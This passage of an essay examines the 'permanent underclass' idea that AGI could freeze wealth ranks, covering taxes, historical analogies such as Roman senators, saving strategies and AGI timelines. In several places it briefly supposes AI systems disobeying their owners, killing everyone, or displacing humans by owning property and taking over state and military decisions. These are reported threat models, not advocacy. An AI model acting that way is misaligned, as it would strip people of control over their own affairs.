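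This objection is serious while most people still live on wages, but it matters much less once wages are a small part of income. It also leaves out what the government does with the tax revenue. Zvi points out that transfers can reduce inequality and also make workers better off. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but think it would be worth it.

Two other taxes avoid some of the problem. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. It would still let ownership become more and more concentrated. A tax on land and other natural resources is also efficient, because nobody can move land abroad or make less of it. Albrecht credits the economist Basil Halperin with pointing out that both taxes could still be collected after wages had disappeared. Trammell and Patel object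 that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income, too little to limit inequality. That could still be enough to prevent poverty. If output per person rose twentyfold and the resource share stayed the same, 5 per cent of output would pay everyone today's average income.

A government could therefore end poverty without changing who is richer than whom. To change that, it would have to give people capital. Imas likes the idea of giving everyone shares, partly because whoever wins the next election could cut a monthly payment that people depend on. But someone would have to choose the shares, and the companies that look dominant now might not end up with the profits.

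Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten reply to L Rudolf L gives eight reasons why wealth ranks might not freeze, and government action is the one he calls "pretty likely". If several AI companies kept one another in check, or if the government had powerful AI of its own, the government would be hard to overthrow and normal democratic rules would still apply. Voters tolerate large fortunes today partly because capitalism produces growth, and they might be less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. Taxes high enough to make fortunes grow more slowly than the economy would eventually make everyone equal.

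He admits that his other reasons are more speculative. AI might kill everyone, or rule so kindly that property stopped mattering. Goods might become so plentiful that there was little left to buy, or people might move into virtual worlds where they could be as rich as they liked. Settlers might spread across a galaxy of 400 billion stars and rarely meet anyone much richer than themselves. Rich people might have thousands of children and divide their fortunes among them, although he notes that others would not do this.

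He also imagines everyone receiving a basic income of $50,000 in a year when investments grow a thousandfold. Someone who saved half of it would have $25 million a year later, far more than a neighbour who had spent everything. But a billionaire with the same return would have $1 trillion, still 40,000 times as much as the saver. Saving could therefore change the order of people near the bottom without bringing any of them closer to the richest in relative terms.

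### Owners may lose too

Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026), accepts that AI will replace workers and argues that the owners will be next. He describes a pyramid with AI doing all the work at the bottom, a thin layer of shareholders in the middle, and the state at the top. The shareholders produce nothing, they don't command the army as the old aristocracy did, and the government doesn't need them as officials. They have nothing but legal titles, which are worth something only because the state enforces them.

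Borretti argues that in a major war, the state would seize factories from their owners. Governments today have a good reason not to do this, since people work and invest less if they expect to lose what they make. An obedient AI would keep working whoever owned the factory. The people running the state would then lose power too, because a state that let AI make its military decisions would beat one that relied on humans, who are slower and need sleep. Enough competition of this kind would leave human leaders with only a ceremonial role.

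Borretti's argument relies on a good deal of conflict, because without a war a government has much less reason to seize companies that already pay taxes. He also assumes that the rich have little political power. He calls this assumption the crux of the disagreement and doubts he can prove it in one post. His argument doesn't depend on AI rebelling, although he thinks AI might not stay obedient.

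Law might hold for longer than he allows. Seizing property today takes officials, police and soldiers, any of whom can refuse an illegal order. If AI did those jobs, a constitution would protect owners only if the AI obeyed the courts even against the government's orders. Alexander suggests governments should ask AI companies to make their models put the government's instructions above the company's. That would help voters tax the owners, but it would also make it easier for a government to seize everything the owners had.

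*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) describes how owners of capital could lose their position without a war. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital and controlled politics in nearly every society. It was ideally placed to fund the new factories and railways, yet within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor force, in many countries peacefully. The new wealth came from a new kind of capital that landowners didn't understand, and much of it went to people who started with one small factory and reinvested the profits.

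Buying a little of everything would not have solved the problem, because most of the growth came from companies that didn't exist yet. If the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1 per cent in each round of growth, they have 37 per cent of their original share left after 100 rounds. If it halves each time, they have a thousandth left after ten. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. The owners could still become much richer than they are now, because the economy would be far larger.

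In Beren's forecast, humanity as a whole loses its position to AI agents that own property and trade on their own account. That requires people to create such agents and let them keep what they earn. Beren sees little direct economic reason to create them, because AI that follows human instructions is more useful to its owner. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replied that people would keep most of the capital if AI were reliably loyal, as aristocrats would have in the industrial revolution if their share of the industrialists and workers had wanted only to make them richer. Another pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families that survived, and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty. The nobles who lost their power but kept some money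 are still an encouraging example for someone who only wants a comfortable life.

The Roman senators are a less encouraging example. Their slave-worked estates could undercut small farmers, many of whom fell into debt and became tenants on land they had once owned. In the late third century the emperor Diocletian made many occupations hereditary, and Constantine later bound many tenants to the land by law, which gave the landowners an underclass that could not leave. But the landowners relied on soldiers to maintain this order, and power gradually passed to the soldiers and then to Germanic military leaders. By the eighth century the senators no longer ruled as a class anywhere in the former western empire, although some families survived by joining the Church or the new nobility.

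Today's owners would depend on AI much as Roman senators depended on their soldiers, and a ruler who took power with AI's help might see other rich people as rivals to remove. Rome's change took centuries and involved repeated invasions, so the comparison is little help in predicting timing. It does show that an underclass can persist even when the owners above it are replaced, because the senators lost their position while the tenants stayed bound to the land under new lords.

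## Whether the slogan is a sound guide to action

If wealth ranks might freeze, the obvious response is to get rich before they do. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives roughly this advice to readers who want themselves, their heirs or their favourite causes to own more than a negligible share of the future. It advises them to start accumulating capital as early as possible, found or join private companies whose value lies in AI technology, and take unusually large risks with their investments. Trammell and Patel warn that "you will probably go bust", but they see no other way to catch up. They advise anyone who reaches the top to save almost everything and become more careful.

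A hypothetical series of bets shows why they recommend so much risk. Suppose someone with $10,000 can make ten bets, each with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. The Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over the long run, would have the person stake a fifth of their money each time. Even ten wins in a row would then produce only about $62,000. Staking everything each time would turn ten wins into about $10 million, the least that Datastream's friends thought would be enough. But the chance of winning all ten bets is 0.6 per cent, and a single loss would leave the person with nothing.

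Few people who mainly want to be comfortable would take that bet. Trammell and Patel themselves say their advice is for people who care more about their place in the distribution than about how much they can buy. This matters because fast growth could let people with small savings buy a lot. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Scott Alexander calculates that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if the economy grew 100-fold. This assumes that the savings grow as fast as the economy, but even if the saver's share of the economy fell by nine tenths, they would have $250,000. The saver would still lose out on anything in fixed supply, such as a house on a particular beach, because richer people could always outbid them.

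### Five possible futures

What a fortune is worth depends on which future arrives.

| Future | What modest savings do | What a fortune adds |
|---|---|---|
| AGI comes late | Pay for retirement and gaps between jobs | The same comfort and freedom as today |
| Wages survive | Make it easier to change occupation | The same, and people can still earn more later |
| Everyone shares in the abundance | Very little, since everyone is comfortable | Luxuries and pride |
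| Ranks freeze and property stays secure | Probably keep their owner comfortable | A position that nobody can reach later |
| Owners lose as well | Perhaps help during the transition | Little, and it may make its owner a target |

In the first two futures, money is useful for ordinary reasons and there is no deadline for earning it. Someone who takes it easy at 27 can still work hard at 40. In the third and fifth, a fortune makes little lasting difference. The special reason to rush to get rich now therefore comes almost entirely from the fourth future.

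Suppose a person gives the fourth future a 10 per cent chance and thinks that, if it came, years of extreme effort would have a 5 per cent chance of lifting them over the line. The effort then has a 0.5 per cent chance of making the difference. For someone offered early equity in a leading AI company, the chance of crossing the line in that future might be 50 per cent, which makes the overall chance 5 per cent.

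These numbers are made up, but multiplying them shows that a person's own opportunities can matter as much as the forecast. A person with ordinary prospects who is *certain* that ranks will freeze has a 5 per cent chance, the same as the doubter with the equity offer. People who repeat the slogan talk mostly about the forecast. For most people, those opportunities barely exist. Sun told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that most people in the world can't escape the underclass by getting a job at OpenAI.

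Whether a one in 200 chance is worth taking depends on what a person has to give up for it. An engineer who likes two jobs equally loses almost nothing by choosing the one that comes with shares. Someone who would have to give up having children makes that sacrifice whether or not the sprint succeeds.

### Saving as insurance

Elon Musk gives the opposite advice. He told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter", according to Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement*. He expects AI to make everything very cheap. Like the slogan, his advice is good in one future and bad in several others. If he is wrong, people who followed it will reach old age with no money, which is worse than having skipped some holidays to build up savings they didn't need.

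Moderate saving works fairly well in nearly every future, and it is more valuable to people who think AI will soon take their jobs. *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an exception to its general advice for these people, but suggests that the ability to change direction quickly would be even more useful. Alexander also recommends saving for a bad transition. Workers in the first industries to be automated might suffer for years before growth made everyone rich. A household that spends $60,000 a year would need $180,000 to get through three years without income, which is a lot of money but far less than $10 million.

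In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sees little benefit, except for pride, in going from a six-digit fortune to an eight-digit one. He also doubts that people need to join an AI company, because an employee's main advantage is the company's stock, and outsiders can buy shares in Google or in companies that own part of OpenAI or Anthropic, though he doesn't recommend putting most of one's savings into them. But he overlooks how much an offer of early equity changes the odds. Employees receive stock as part of their pay, often years before the public can buy it, while outsiders need to have money already.

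One commenter on L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) expected that a person could buy a planet after AGI for the price of a house today, and thought this was a reason not to save. The commenter argued that living in a nice house instead of saving half your income in a cheap flat makes a big difference to your life now, while owning a whole planet instead of half of one would make very little.

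Another reader replied that money might buy a longer life, and the commenter agreed that a whole planet could then be worth almost twice as much as half of one. Others suggested that the rich might pay to become more intelligent or energetic. These are better reasons than pride for wanting a fortune, unless governments give everyone the same treatments.

### Other uses for the same years

L Rudolf L wrote that he would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of his essay, and slightly sad if someone gave up an ambitious plan to influence AI and joined Anthropic to build up safe savings. He accepts that his argument makes personal finance over the next two to ten years more important. But if society is about to become static, these may also be the last years in which an outsider can change it, and he wants readers to use them for something ambitious. In a later comment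 he said that if he had to choose one thing for a bystander to build up, he would choose social connections over money, because they would help in futures where money is useless and make people happier in the meantime.

Alexander makes a similar argument in "Moon Ownership", a January 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks futures in which oligarchs take everything are a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and unlimited plenty. If such a future is coming, he argues, the last chance to get rich is also the last chance to change the world, because anyone able to change the world could find someone to pay them for it. He compares the present to classical Athens, where it would have been a waste to spend a lifetime trying to become the richest olive merchant. He also notes that Christians still honour St Veronica, who is remembered only for giving Jesus a cloth to wipe his face.

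The essay's title comes from a joke that, in the worst case, even the losers would own a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because he has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. Alexander later said he had got the tone wrong and restated the point seriously. He argued that after 100-fold growth, charities and governments would need to redistribute only 1 per cent of wealth to keep people without savings as well off as they are today. In the United States, about 2 per cent of income now goes to others through charity and 25 per cent through government.

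Those figures come from a society in which governments still need their citizens to work, and L Rudolf L expects that to change. One reader who sided with him thought that generosity towards strangers might not survive the cultural changes that very powerful AI would bring. This is a good reason to have some savings, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a fortune. Alexander's appeal to posterity has a different weakness. Being remembered is also a kind of status, so the appeal won't persuade someone who mainly wants their children to be safe.

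People who want money for a cause have a better reason to earn a lot of it, though perhaps not to keep it. The commenter who brought up planets argued that people now spend only billions of dollars trying to influence how companies develop AGI, while savers with something like a hundred trillion dollars would compete for influence afterwards. Another reader objected that most of those savings would never go to such causes, because less than 3 per cent of income goes to broadly altruistic ones today. The same reader guessed some numbers, including that an extra $10 billion for AI safety would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 per cent. On those numbers, giving now was still about 100 times better than saving to give later.

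### Effects on AI development and politics

People who act on the slogan may bring its deadline closer. Sun told 80,000 Hours that the AI community itself spreads the belief that people without equity in frontier AI will have no economic leverage, and that this belief helps explain why so much talent is flowing into a few companies. Each recruit gains valuable shares and changes the date only slightly, so joining can make sense for each of them even if together they speed up AI and leave everyone with less time.

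Critics also object on moral grounds that someone who expects AI to impoverish billions of people, and who helps to build it in return for shares, is using fear of the underclass as an excuse. The usual reply is that the company would hire someone else. That may be true, but it is a weak defence of work that a person believes is harmful. The objection has less force against people who join to make AI safer, or who don't expect it to impoverish anyone.

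Competition for rank also can't rescue most people. If everyone works twice as hard to get into the richest 1 per cent, 99 per cent will still fail, whereas a law that shares out ownership could help everyone. Defenders of the slogan can fairly answer that one person can't change the law alone, and that a rich person can pay for a campaign. But voting or helping with someone else's campaign takes hours rather than a career, so only people who give every spare hour to a start-up have to choose between political action and trying to get rich.

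The public may be more open to such laws than the slogan implies. In July 2026, *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, 2026) reported a survey in which most Americans supported forcing AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund. Winning support in a survey is much easier than passing a law. But such a law could halve the stakes of people who had escaped by acquiring AI shares, so it is a risk to that strategy. Those people would also have a reason to oppose it.

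### When the deadline falls

Someone who says "you have X years" never has to admit a mistake, because if three years pass and people still have jobs, they can announce three more. Someone who puts off having a family for a three-year sprint, then extends it twice, has put it off for nine years. A version that names a year is easier to check, and Jayden Clark's joke about 2027 is about to be tested.

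Serious forecasts give dates, but the dates differ widely. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel thinks AI research rewards the same combination of persistence and wide knowledge as mathematics, and has results that are easy to measure. Direct evidence of acceleration also comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI.

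Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI improving itself will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts this chance above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. They disagree mainly about how much AI could speed up its own development without more computing power.

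Forecast dates for AGI can also move closer. In 2025, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opened with a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades", or until about 2055. Trammell and Patel cite an older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined median forecast for when machines could automate all human work was just after 2100.

Patel's 2030 is a date for AI matching the best experts, and Erdil's 2040 is a date for full automation. Both could be right, because the first might happen years before the second. The slogan's deadline depends on full automation, because people can still save from their wages until then.

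The advice depends heavily on when AGI is expected to freeze the distribution of wealth. An engineer who saves $200,000 a year and earns a 5 per cent return would have about $630,000 after three years, near the start of 2030, and about $3.9 million after 14 years, at the end of 2040. A nearer deadline makes the rush to get rich feel more urgent but less likely to succeed. On the earlier date, even a very high salary can't produce $10 million in time, so only people who already have equity, or a good offer of it, have much chance of escaping. Everyone else would do better to build up a few years of living costs, avoid large debts and be wary of degrees that take a decade to pay off.

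A 2040 deadline leaves time for a long degree, a change of career and a family. Hardly anyone could keep up an all-out effort for 14 years, and steady saving would achieve more. But a median forecast of 2040 means an even chance that full automation comes sooner, so someone planning for that date should still build up emergency savings first.
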